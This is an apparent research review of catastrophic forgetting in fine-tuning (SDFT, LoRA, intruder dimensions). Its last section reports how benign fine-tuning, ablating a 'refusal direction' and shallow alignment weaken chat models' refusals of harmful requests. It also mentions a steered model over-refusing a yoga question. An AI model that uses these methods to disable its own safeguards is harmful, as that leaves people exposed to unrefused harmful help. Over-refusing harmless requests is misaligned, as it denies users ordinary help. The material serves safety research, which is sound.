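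Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, which many tasks lack. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, avoid this by using the model as its own teacher. The model writes an answer to a prompt. A slowly updated copy then receives the same prompt plus a worked example of the right answer, and training moves the model's next-token probabilities towards the copy's at each point in the model's answer. They report higher accuracy on the new task and much less forgetting than with supervised fine-tuning. But the method, SDFT, doesn't limit how far the model moves. As *iSDFT* (2026) notes, SDFT's objective is to match the teacher completely.

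### The reply: better settings for supervised fine-tuning

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reran several of these comparisons and found that much of the gap came from the training settings. In the SDFT paper's tool-use experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, they lowered the learning rate for supervised fine-tuning from 0.00005 to 0.00001 and the batch size from 64 to 16. The model scored 1.03 points lower on tool use, a difference of one question on the 97-question test, but kept 9.27 points more of its earlier abilities.

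| Training | Tool use | Earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.2% | 65.0% |
| Supervised, higher rate and batch size | 67.4% | 54.3% |
| Supervised, lower rate and batch size | 66.3% | 63.5% |
| SDFT | 67.4% | 64.4% |

They did the same for four of Chen and colleagues' experiments with Llama models. Each cell below shows the change on the new task in points, then the change in earlier abilities.

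| Model and new task | Supervised, higher rate | Supervised, lower rate | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, exam questions (MMLU) | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| 8B, following instructions | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| 1B, exam questions (MMLU) | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| 1B, following instructions | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

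The first row is the most striking because the gentler settings did better on both counts. They turned a loss of 33 points into a slight gain, even though the training data was just as off-policy. In the smaller model, GRPO still kept more.

Joshi and colleagues also trained a model on chemistry questions and then on tool use. When they lowered the learning rate and batch size in the second stage, supervised fine-tuning preserved the model's chemistry performance about as well as SDFT did.

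These results apply less clearly to *RL's Razor*, which compared each method at its best. Its supervised runs already included a learning rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of 16, which did well in the tool-use rerun, so the gap it found between methods wasn't the result of one badly chosen setting. The gap could still shrink, because *RL's Razor* used a smaller model and tried no lower learning rates. Joshi and colleagues also had trouble reproducing all the forgetting reported in the SDFT paper, even when they chose settings only for new-task performance, and they don't know why.

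### What the high-rate models lost

In these experiments, scores fell much more on tests that require a written answer than on tests with fixed options. In the higher-rate tool-use run, the score for following instructions fell from 73.3% to 40.1% and the score for writing code from 64.0% to 47.4%, but MMLU, which is multiple choice, only fell from 71.8% to 70.5%. Across Joshi and colleagues' three main tasks, the highest learning rate lowered scores by 20 to 49 points on the written-answer tests, two of which concern safety, and by 3 to 8 points on the fixed-option tests.

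So the models seem to have kept most of their factual knowledge but become much worse at producing a usable answer, which would mostly be a loss of access or format. They could also have lost skill, since writing a working program takes more than picking an option, and guessing raises scores on fixed-option tests. Joshi and colleagues suggest checking this by testing the same abilities both ways, with fixed options and with answers the model must write itself.

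*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives an example in which fine-tuning raised a model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following instructions about format. The paper reports that supervised fine-tuning reduced general ability by an average of 33.2 points, so severe forgetting still occurs even though gentler settings exist.

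### What on-policy training still explains

The results of Joshi and colleagues' fuller comparison are more mixed than their headline claim. They tried 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size for supervised fine-tuning and twice as many settings for SDFT, then picked the one with the highest sum of new-task gain and retention. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B in points.

| New task | Supervised: gained / forgot | SDFT: gained / forgot |
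|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 / 1.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 / 2.8 | 28.5 / 2.1 |
| US bar exam questions | 23.3 / 9.9 | 26.7 / 5.4 |

On the first two tasks, supervised fine-tuning and SDFT perform about equally well. On the bar exam, SDFT is clearly better, and the difference is larger if the model may forget only a little. With forgetting capped at 3 points, supervised fine-tuning gained 7.3 points and SDFT gained 18.5. On the chemistry task, a third pass through the data at a low learning rate did not match the gains from a higher rate. So supervised fine-tuning may fall short when a task needs large changes to the model, even with careful settings.

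SDFT's forgetting also worsens more gradually as the learning rate rises, and in some cases it forgets less even at the worst settings. In the Llama reruns, GRPO never lost more than 2 points, even without being tuned for retention. This matters because many developers choose settings by new-task performance alone. On the chemistry task, doing that with supervised fine-tuning added 2.2 points of new learning and 7.1 points of forgetting. With SDFT, it added 3.2 points of forgetting.

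SDFT is robust, but it takes about 1.9 times as much computing as supervised training because the model has to write answers as it learns. Choosing supervised fine-tuning settings that preserve earlier abilities also takes extra work, but less than it might seem. Joshi and colleagues could usually find the best setting, or one close to it, by testing four combinations instead of 21, and they needed to measure only three kinds of earlier ability, instead of nine, to guide the choice.

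Limited capacity doesn't explain much of the forgetting in these experiments. The same 7-billion-parameter model could learn a task with or without losing much of its earlier ability, so it must have had room for both the task and that ability. Joshi and colleagues found the same pattern at 14 billion parameters.

The claim that distance from the original model predicts forgetting may well still hold. Joshi and colleagues show that supervised training can retain old abilities, but they don't show that it can do so while moving the model far from the original. A lower learning rate could work by keeping the model close. They looked for a warning sign during training and found none in the size of the weight changes or in the loss on the new task. They don't report trying the KL divergence on the new task, which *RL's Razor* recommends. Measuring it in their pairs of high-rate and low-rate runs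 would be a good test of the claim. If both models were equally far from the original, something other than distance would have to explain a 33-point difference in what they forgot.

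## Whether low-rank adapters learn less and forget less

LoRA freezes a model's weights and trains a small low-rank addition to each matrix. Developers often choose it because it takes less memory than full fine-tuning, and many also expect it to protect old abilities. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama 2 7B in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. LoRA preserved much more of the model's earlier ability than full fine-tuning did when the new material was code, but hardly any more when it was mathematics. The paper's title, which has become the usual summary of the evidence, leaves out this difference.

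### The original experiments

Biderman and colleagues trained the model with either continued pretraining or instruction tuning. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or of web pages about mathematics. Instruction tuning used much smaller question-and-answer datasets, with 73 million tokens on programming or 103 million on mathematics, for up to 16 passes. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. Even at rank 256, an adapter has only an eighth as many parameters as the 4096 by 4096 matrix it modifies.

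"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" measured learning on HumanEval (164 short programming problems) and GSM8K (school math word problems). It measured retention as the average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and science: HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge. The table shows the scores after 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining.

| Training | Code: HumanEval | Code: retention | Mathematics: GSM8K | Mathematics: retention |
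|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 16.2% | 63.5% | 15.8% | 63.7% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 19.6% | 62.6% | 16.3% | 62.7% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 22.4% | 61.7% | 20.2% | 61.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 26.3% | 54.5% | 29.3% | 61.8% |

On code, full fine-tuning learned the most and forgot the most. On mathematics, it scored nine points higher than the best LoRA model, which used rank 256, and retained just as much. The mathematical web pages are mostly ordinary English, which may be why neither method forgot much.

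Part of the retention gap on code exists because full fine-tuning had learned more by then. After 4 billion tokens, full fine-tuning scored 21.8% on HumanEval and 59.9% on retention. The rank-256 adapter needed all 20 billion tokens to reach 22.4% on HumanEval, and it scored 61.7% on retention. At roughly equal programming skill, LoRA's retention advantage is 1.8 points instead of 7.2.

Instruction tuning on code provides much better evidence for LoRA. After four passes, the rank-256 model scored 49.8% on HumanEval, with retention at 63.1%. Full fine-tuning took eight passes to reach 49.7%, and by then its retention had fallen to 44.6%. Standard methods for preventing overfitting, weight decay and dropout, did not bring full fine-tuning's retention close to LoRA's.

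On mathematics questions, by contrast, full fine-tuning learned more for the same amount of forgetting. It scored 64.1% on GSM8K after two passes and retained 59.9%. The rank-256 adapter also retained 59.9% after four passes, but scored 62.5% on GSM8K.

Biderman and colleagues also tried a mixture of about 326,000 examples, including conversations, science questions and code, which is closer to the data developers usually use to tune a chat model. After two passes, full fine-tuning had the highest retention (66.0%, against 64.9% to 65.3% for LoRA) and the highest GSM8K score. By the sixth pass, it had forgotten the most. Stopping early would have avoided this forgetting and given up almost no gains.

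They trained only one model per setting, so some of the smaller differences could be noise. They conclude that LoRA seems to offer the better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning for mathematics, which is a more modest claim than the paper's title.

### Whether LoRA learns less

In instruction tuning, LoRA can learn about as much as full fine-tuning if the rank is high enough. On code, ranks 16 and 64 scored only 35.8% and 41.7% after four passes over the training data, but rank 256 matched full fine-tuning's best score. In continued pretraining, no rank matched full fine-tuning, and the gap grew with the amount of data.

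The adapter's limited capacity could explain this. A rank-16 adapter for Llama 2 7B has about 40 million weights. The 20 billion tokens of code provide about 500 tokens per weight, while the programming questions provide fewer than two.

LoRA may also have learned less code than it could have because its learning rate was too low. For continued pretraining on code, the paper lists a rate of 0.00001 for both LoRA and full fine-tuning, although in instruction tuning LoRA did best at about ten times the rate of full fine-tuning. A low rate can't easily explain the whole gap, because LoRA also fell far behind on the mathematical web pages, where its rate was four times as high as full fine-tuning's.

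The scaling factor α also matters. For a rank-256 adapter on the programming questions, an α of 512 worked much better than an α of 256 or 32 at every learning rate tested. Biderman and colleagues suggest that some earlier studies saw no benefit from higher ranks because they had not raised α along with the rank.

*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 post by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, is more favourable to LoRA. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) cites it as evidence that ordinary LoRA can be highly competitive with the right settings. This agrees with the instruction-tuning results, in which LoRA caught up once the rank and α were high enough.

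Biderman and colleagues examined the weight changes from full fine-tuning to find out why LoRA fell behind in continued pretraining. In one 4096 by 4096 matrix, capturing 90% of the change required a rank of more than 1,500. Adding random noise to a matrix also produces a high-rank change, so this result doesn't show that learning code requires that many directions. The researchers accept that a low-rank solution could exist even if full fine-tuning doesn't find it.

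### Forgetting at equal accuracy

Whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning depends on which models one compares. Suppose that, at the learning rate where each method learns best, full fine-tuning gains 30 points on a new task and loses 10 on old ones, while LoRA gains 25 and loses 4. LoRA forgot less but also learned less, so a fairer comparison would use two models that both gained 25 points. The result would still depend on the settings, because full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate might gain 25 points and lose only 3. The most demanding comparison uses the whole learning-forgetting frontier, meaning the best retention each method can reach at each level of new-task performance.

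Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods at about equal accuracy in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small model from 2019 that predicts missing words, on six classification tasks. On MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, full fine-tuning scored 87.5% and LoRA scored 86.8% to 87.4%, depending on the rank. For all six tasks, the loss on pretraining text rose less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. LoRA can therefore forget less even when it has learned about as much.

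This advantage disappeared with other settings. In a series of rank-8 runs on MNLI, LoRA with a high learning rate forgot more than full fine-tuning, although accuracy on the new task was similar. Keeping α at 8 instead of raising it with the rank also made LoRA forget more, again with little effect on accuracy. These results suggest that following Biderman and colleagues' advice to use the highest learning rate at which LoRA trains stably may harm retention, even if that rate is best for learning.

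Shuttleworth and colleagues used only one learning rate for full fine-tuning, so their comparison doesn't show whether full fine-tuning would have forgotten less at a different rate. They also studied Llama 2 7B, but mostly used models that Biderman and colleagues had released, so those results are not an independent replication.

### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues trace much of LoRA's forgetting to what they call intruder dimensions. To find them, they split each weight matrix into its rank-one components:

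W = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each component measures how much of the input lies along the direction vᵢ, multiplies that amount by σᵢ, and adds the result to the output along the direction uᵢ. Components with a large σᵢ therefore have the most influence. After full fine-tuning, the largest components still point in nearly the same directions as before. After LoRA, some of them point in new directions. An output direction y of the tuned matrix is an intruder dimension if

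maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

where the xᵢ are the output directions of the original matrix and ε is a chosen threshold. A direction can differ from every one of the originals, even though together they span the whole space, because it can contain a little of each. With 4,096 dimensions, its highest similarity to any of them can be as low as 1/√4096, or about 0.016.

LoRA has to concentrate its change in a few directions, and a large enough change along one of them makes that direction one of the most influential in the matrix. In Llama 2 7B, intruder dimensions appeared at ranks up to at least 256 but not in a rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics.

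In the MNLI runs, forgetting was strongly correlated with the number of intruder dimensions (rank correlation 0.97), while accuracy had no clear relation to that number. But higher learning rates increase both forgetting and the number of intruder dimensions, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

To test for a causal link, the researchers shrank the largest intruder dimension in each matrix after training:

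W_edited = W_tuned − (1 − λ) σ u vᵀ

A λ of 1 leaves the matrix unchanged, and a λ of 0 removes the component. The table shows how the edit changed new-task accuracy and forgetting in Llama 2 7B, as percentages of their values before the edit.

| New task and rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 16 | −2.7% | −28.2% | −15.0% | −46.5% |
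| Mathematics, 64 | +0.3% | −14.2% | −5.8% | −29.1% |
| Mathematics, 256 | +0.5% | −15.5% | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| Code, 16 | −0.1% | −13.2% | −1.6% | −37.5% |
| Code, 64 | +0.3% | −4.3% | −5.0% | −12.7% |
| Code, 256 | −0.9% | −7.0% | −4.3% | −12.8% |

With λ at 0.7, the edit reduced forgetting and only slightly weakened the new skill. With λ at 0.3, the damage to the new skill varied a lot. The rank-256 mathematics model's forgetting fell by a third and it kept almost all of its accuracy, but the rank-16 model lost 15% of its accuracy.

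The experiment shows that intruder dimensions contribute to forgetting, but it is less clear that they do more harm than the rest of LoRA's change. As a control, the researchers shrank pretrained components of similar size. This increased forgetting, but shrinking pretrained components should do harm in any case. A better control would be to shrink LoRA's whole change until accuracy fell by the same amount, because averaging tuned weights with the original ones also restores many old abilities.

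### Comparing the methods across learning rates

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning across the full range of tradeoffs between learning and forgetting. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and a GPT-2 model with about 123 million parameters that they had pretrained themselves. They ran each method at four or five learning rates and also tested models from partway through training. For every LoRA model, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less.

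In the GPT-2 experiments, higher ranks generally gave LoRA a better trade-off between learning and forgetting. If limiting the rank were the reason LoRA protects old abilities, lower ranks should have done better. In Kalajdzievski's law, too, the number of adapter weights affects forgetting much less than the number of training steps.

Liu and colleagues say their results are compatible with those of Biderman and colleagues. When they compared the methods at the learning rate where each learned best, LoRA again learned less and forgot less. But full fine-tuning also learns less and forgets less at a lower learning rate. A developer willing to give up some of the new skill to preserve old abilities can therefore lower the learning rate of full fine-tuning instead of switching to LoRA, and in these experiments lowering it gave the better result.

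However, the Llama experiment used the same mathematics questions on which Biderman and colleagues had found a better trade-off for full fine-tuning. LoRA's large advantage was in instruction tuning on code, but Liu and colleagues list LoRA learning rates only for mathematics. They have not shown that full fine-tuning can match LoRA's retention on code.

A similar test on code might well reduce LoRA's advantage. In Biderman and colleagues' learning-rate search, full fine-tuning learned code best at 0.00005, five times its best rate for mathematics. At two other rates, it reached at least 90% of its best score. If either rate was below 0.00005, it might have caused much less forgetting, as lower rates did in the reruns by Joshi and colleagues.

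The main subject of Liu and colleagues' paper is the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. They pretrained GPT-2 with either AdamW or Muon, a newer optimiser, then fine-tuned each model with both. Full fine-tuning forgot least for a given amount of learning when it used the same optimiser as pretraining. Their explanation starts from an approximation of the damage that a change ΔW does to a matrix's old function:

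damage ≈ ½ E‖ΔW x‖²

Here x is the matrix's input when the model processes pretraining text, and E is the average over that text. AdamW tends to move all the weights by similar amounts. If no weight moves by more than η, no output can shift by more than η times the sum of the absolute values in x. When x has length 1, that sum is 1 if only one coordinate is nonzero and 10 if x is spread evenly over 100 coordinates, so the possible shift is ten times as large in the second case. AdamW should therefore do less damage when the inputs are concentrated in a few coordinates, and models pretrained with AdamW have more concentrated inputs than those pretrained with Muon.

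The paper's proof depends on several simplifying assumptions and compares only optimisers, so it doesn't cover LoRA, although the paper includes a remark arguing that an adapter can't match the best kind of update. But the approximation helps explain why a low rank doesn't guarantee retention. A rank-one change does no damage if no old inputs have a component along the direction it responds to, but it can do a lot if many of them do.

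Biderman and colleagues used Lion to fine-tune Llama 2 on code, although the model was originally trained with AdamW. Liu and colleagues place the two optimisers in the same family, so the mismatch probably doesn't explain the heavy forgetting in the code experiments.

### Training on several tasks in a row

Experiments with sequences of tasks seem to contradict one another. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, Pandey (2026) trained BERT-base, another small language model, on four classification tasks in turn. Accuracy on the first three tasks later fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA. But final accuracy over all four tasks was higher with full fine-tuning (64.5%) than with LoRA (59.5%).

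Adding back what the models forgot on three of the four tasks gives their average score immediately after training on each task, about 79% for full fine-tuning and 60% for LoRA. Always choosing the more common answer would also score about 60% on these four tests, so the LoRA models may have learned almost nothing that they could later forget. A likely reason is that Pandey used a learning rate of 0.00002 for both methods, while LoRA usually needs a much higher one.

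Pandey suggests LoRA helps because it keeps nearly all the original weights frozen. In experiments that froze different shares of the model, forgetting dropped sharply once more than about 95% of the weights were frozen. But a model with so few trainable weights may also learn less, so this result needs the same check. Training with elastic weight consolidation led to 15.5 points of forgetting but an average accuracy of 67.0%, higher than either method in the main comparison.

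When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Both methods did equally well on the first task, but performance on earlier tasks declined faster with LoRA at every rank, and fastest at low ranks. The researchers merged each adapter into the model before training the next one, which let the intruder dimensions from each task build up. Merging also weakens the limit on rank, because six successive rank-8 changes can add up to a change of rank 48. Keeping a separate adapter for each task would avoid both effects, provided that the system can select the right one.

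LoRA also doesn't prevent forgetting when a model learns new facts. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions the models had answered incorrectly, then retested them on questions they had answered correctly. With full fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 1.5B learned the answers to 168 MMLU questions and forgot the answers to 188 others. Yang and colleagues report similar forgetting with LoRA.

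Their analysis suggests why. For a small step with learning rate η, the loss on old material changes by about

ΔL_old ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

where g_old and g_new are the gradients of the loss on the old and new material. The old loss rises whenever their dot product is negative, meaning that they pull the weights in opposing directions. A low-rank adapter restricts the directions in which training can move the weights, but the old and new material can still conflict within those directions.

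### Adapters of similar size that forget different amounts

Li and colleagues compared six adapter methods on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 20,000 examples of mathematics or code. They chose a learning rate for each method and trained every model with three random seeds. Plain LoRA usually caused the smallest rise in loss on encyclopedia text.

Low-rank adapters can also forget very different amounts. PiSSA trains a low-rank addition to the original matrix, as LoRA does, but starts it from the matrix's largest components instead of from zero. In the code experiment with Llama, the loss on encyclopedia text rose by 0.043 with PiSSA and 0.011 with LoRA, although the two adapters had about the same number of weights. PiSSA scored higher on one programming test (40.5% against 37.0%) and slightly lower on the other.

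LoRA did not always forget least. For Qwen trained on mathematics with the smallest adapters, Li and colleagues chose a high learning rate for LoRA, and it forgot the most of the six methods. Their main comparison doesn't include full fine-tuning, so it doesn't test whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning does.

In another experiment, the researchers returned the largest components of each original matrix to their original directions. For all six methods, this reduced forgetting more than restoring the medium-sized or small components did. With LoRA on Llama, it removed about half of the forgetting but lowered mathematics accuracy by 27 points. With Qwen, the same edit lowered accuracy by only one point. Reducing forgetting without losing the new skill is therefore sometimes harder than the best results with intruder dimensions suggest.

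Li and colleagues reviewed 64 papers on adapters and found only seven that clearly used separate validation data to choose from at least three learning rates for each method. Claims that a particular adapter forgets less may therefore often result from a badly chosen learning rate for the method it was compared with.

### What the retention tests measure

Most of these experiments measure forgetting without showing whether the old knowledge survived. The three retention tests that Biderman and colleagues used at least limit the effect of format loss, because the grading program compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers and the model doesn't have to write anything. A model that wraps its answers in code could fail a written test and still do well on these.

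The wrong output format is therefore unlikely to explain the worst result. After 16 passes through the programming questions, the fully fine-tuned model had an average retention score of 41.4%, while guessing would score about 33%. The LoRA models scored between 51.0% and 60.9%. The fully fine-tuned model may have lost much of its earlier ability, but it could also have become worse at recognising what an English passage calls for, which would be a loss of access.

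These tests can also miss changes that matter to users. Joshi and colleagues found much larger drops on tests that require a written answer than on tests with fixed options. On tests with written answers, the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning could be larger or smaller than Biderman and colleagues found.

The other studies mostly measure different things. Li and colleagues measured loss on general text, as did Liu and colleagues for GPT-2, but that loss can rise because of a change in style. Shuttleworth and colleagues, in their six-task sequence, retrained the output layer for each old task before testing it. This makes the test more like a linear probe, so the faster decline with LoRA probably reflects changes in the model's internal features and not only in its output layer.

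If an adapter remains separate from the model, switching it off restores the original model exactly. This is useful in practice, but it isn't evidence that the tuned model kept its old knowledge, because it is like copying back the original weights.

Even a merged adapter leaves much of each matrix's behaviour intact. A rank-16 change to a matrix with 4,096 input dimensions has no effect on inputs in a subspace of at least 4,080 dimensions. Inputs to later layers may still change, since they depend on the outputs of earlier ones. The large unaffected subspace makes it plausible that much of what LoRA models forget is still stored but inaccessible, though none of these studies tested that directly. Researchers could do so by running the held-out retraining test on a LoRA model and a fully fine-tuned one with equal new-task scores.

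## How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken those refusals even when the new data has no harmful content or intent. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found this after training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat for one pass on either Alpaca or Dolly, two public datasets of ordinary instructions. They gave the models 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that got the worst score.

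| Model | New data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more. Refusals of requests about malware and fraud were among the most affected. Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes but tested neither. The models might have forgotten their safety training, or training on helpful answers might have shifted them from caution towards helpfulness.

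### Newer models and different kinds of data

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on eight newer chat models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They trained each model on five harmless datasets with three random seeds, using rank-16 LoRA and 1,600 examples per run. They also fully fine-tuned two of the models on three of the datasets, bringing the total to 138 tuned models.

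Two language models judged the answers to 288 harmful requests and agreed on 98.7% of the LoRA models' answers. Cao and colleagues counted a model's refusals as weakened if its compliance rate on these requests rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 models. The judges counted even partial help as compliance, so these rates are not comparable with the 2023 figures.

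Fine-tuning on general instructions weakened refusals the most. In the seven models other than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only part of its weights for each token, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA runs, Dolly in 18, and Code-Alpaca, a set of programming instructions, in 15. The median increases in compliance were 22, 22 and 15 points, respectively. School math problems and medical exam questions usually changed compliance by only a few points, except in OLMo 2 13B, where math problems raised it by 23 to 35 points.

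Kotha and colleagues' account of inferred tasks suggests a possible reason. Many harmful requests are worded like everyday instructions, so training a model to answer such instructions directly may also lead it to answer harmful requests. Math problems look different from harmful requests, so training on them should weaken refusals less. This doesn't explain the OLMo result, however.

Full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than LoRA did. When trained on the same three instruction datasets, Llama 3.1 8B complied with an average of 76% of harmful requests after full fine-tuning and 44% after LoRA. For Qwen3 8B, the averages were 52% and 27%. But Cao and colleagues used only one learning rate for each method and applied LoRA only to the attention weights, so the comparison doesn't show which method weakens refusals more for the same amount of learning.

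### Reading harmfulness at two positions

A model that refuses less may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but comply anyway. To find out which, Cao and colleagues trained linear probes on each original model to separate 432 harmful requests from 432 harmless ones. They then froze the probes and applied them to the tuned models, using new requests. Probes retrained on the tuned models could show that the information was still there in some form, but frozen probes also test whether the models still encode it in the same way.

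They read the activations at two positions. One is the last token of the request, by which point the model has processed the whole request. The other is the last token of the chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The model computes the first token of its answer at this second position.

The main score was AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because this score stayed close to 1, the researchers also measured how far apart the two groups were:

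d′ = (mean score of harmful requests − mean score of harmless requests) / standard deviation

At the request's last token, the probe still separated harmful from harmless requests in every tuned model, with an AUROC of at least 0.9987 and 97% to 113% of the original separation d′. These models included a version of Ministral 8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests, up from 24.3% before fine-tuning. Where refusals had weakened, the activations had typically moved by about half the distance between the average harmful and the average harmless request, but the two groups were still about as far apart along the direction that the probe reads.

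Where refusals had weakened, a median of 38% of the separation remained at the template's last token, compared with 87% where they had held. The table gives the range for each model.

| Model | Complied before | Complied after, refusals weakened | Separation left, weakened | Separation left, held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 34–59% | 27–34% | 89–102% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.1% | 23–34% | 44–53% | 62–89% |
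| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 46–92% | 44–49% | 69–96% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3% | 18–24% | 33–37% | 42–94% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1.0% | 12–48% | 20–45% | 46–93% |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.4% | 13–36% | 35–49% | 51–85% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.1% | 13–22% | 57–76% | 88–99% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.7% | 11–22% | 41–50% | 78–91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full fine-tuning | 0.7% | 54–84% | 23–26% | none held |
| Qwen3 8B, full fine-tuning | 3.1% | 41–71% | 32–41% | none held |

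Even at this position, AUROC never fell below 0.981. Ranking can remain accurate despite such a large loss of separation. In a hypothetical case where the scores in each group follow a bell curve and d′ falls from 8 to 3, the probe still ranks a harmful request above a harmless one about 98% of the time. But a fixed threshold works less well. Where refusals had weakened, the original threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at the template's last token, and at most 3% at the request's last token.

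The scores of harmful requests moved towards those of harmless requests, which stayed the same. Across all 138 models, those whose compliance had risen more kept less of the separation between the two (rank correlation −0.87). The measure is less useful for comparing different models. Qwen3 32B kept 57% to 76% of its separation in runs that raised compliance by 11 to 20 points, while some Gemma runs kept only 42% to 50% even though compliance rose by at most 8 points.

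The same pattern appeared across requests within a single model. On a scale where 0 is the original model's average harmless request and 1 is its average harmful one, the median position at the template's last token was 0.62 for requests the tuned models still refused and 0.39 for those they complied with. At the request's last token, the requests they complied with were still at 0.95. The original model's scores poorly predicted which requests the tuned models would comply with, so the requests they complied with were mostly not borderline cases from the start.

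The drift also came early. In the LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusals, the median separation had fallen to 50% after 25 of the 200 steps, close to its final 45%, while compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. This order is consistent with the change at this token causing the loss of refusals, but some other change could cause both.

Cao and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that reasons before it answers. After training on instructions, the separation survived at the request's last token but fell to between 60% and 70% at the template's last token. The tuned model also mostly stopped reasoning, so comparing its compliance before and after training gives little evidence about refusals alone.

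### The refusal direction

Earlier experiments on unmodified chat models suggest that activations near the end of the template affect refusals. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. The researchers subtracted each model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones, at several layers and template tokens, then chose the difference that controlled refusals best. By changing the activations, they could test whether this direction causes refusals, which a probe cannot do. Removing the direction greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding it made models refuse harmless ones, and one model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

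Cao and colleagues measured a similar difference in their tuned models. At the template's last token, a median of 43% of the separation along the original direction remained in models whose refusals had weakened, compared with 88% in models whose refusals had held. At the request's last token, the median was 101% in both groups.

The directions for harmfulness and refusal probably represent different things. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues that separated a direction for harmfulness at the end of the request from one for refusal after it. Some jailbreak prompts suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Benign fine-tuning seems to have a similar effect.

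Describing refusal with a single direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 groups of refusals, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals of tasks the model can't do, and found that they had distinct directions. But steering a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

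It is still unclear whether the drift made the tuned models refuse less. Any fine-tuning on answers changes the activations at the template's last token, because the model computes the first answer token there. As a control, Cao and colleagues froze a probe that detected whether a request was long, a property unrelated to harm. It kept 72% of its separation at this token where refusals had held and 58% where they had weakened. The harmfulness probe kept more than 72% in the first group and much less than 58% in the second, so a general change in activations doesn't explain the whole pattern.

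Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. One direct way to test for causation would be to restore the lost separation inside a tuned model and check whether the model again refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones.

### Safety training and the first words of an answer

The end of the template may matter so much because safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 7B Chat started 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also found that, over a set of harmful answers, the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of chat models and their base models was much larger at the first few tokens than later.

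Even a base model can seem safe if its answer starts with the right words. The Llama 2 7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only to 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". It had no safety training, so it must have learned from ordinary text that such openings usually lead to a refusal. Conversely, the chat model often continued an answer that had begun harmfully.

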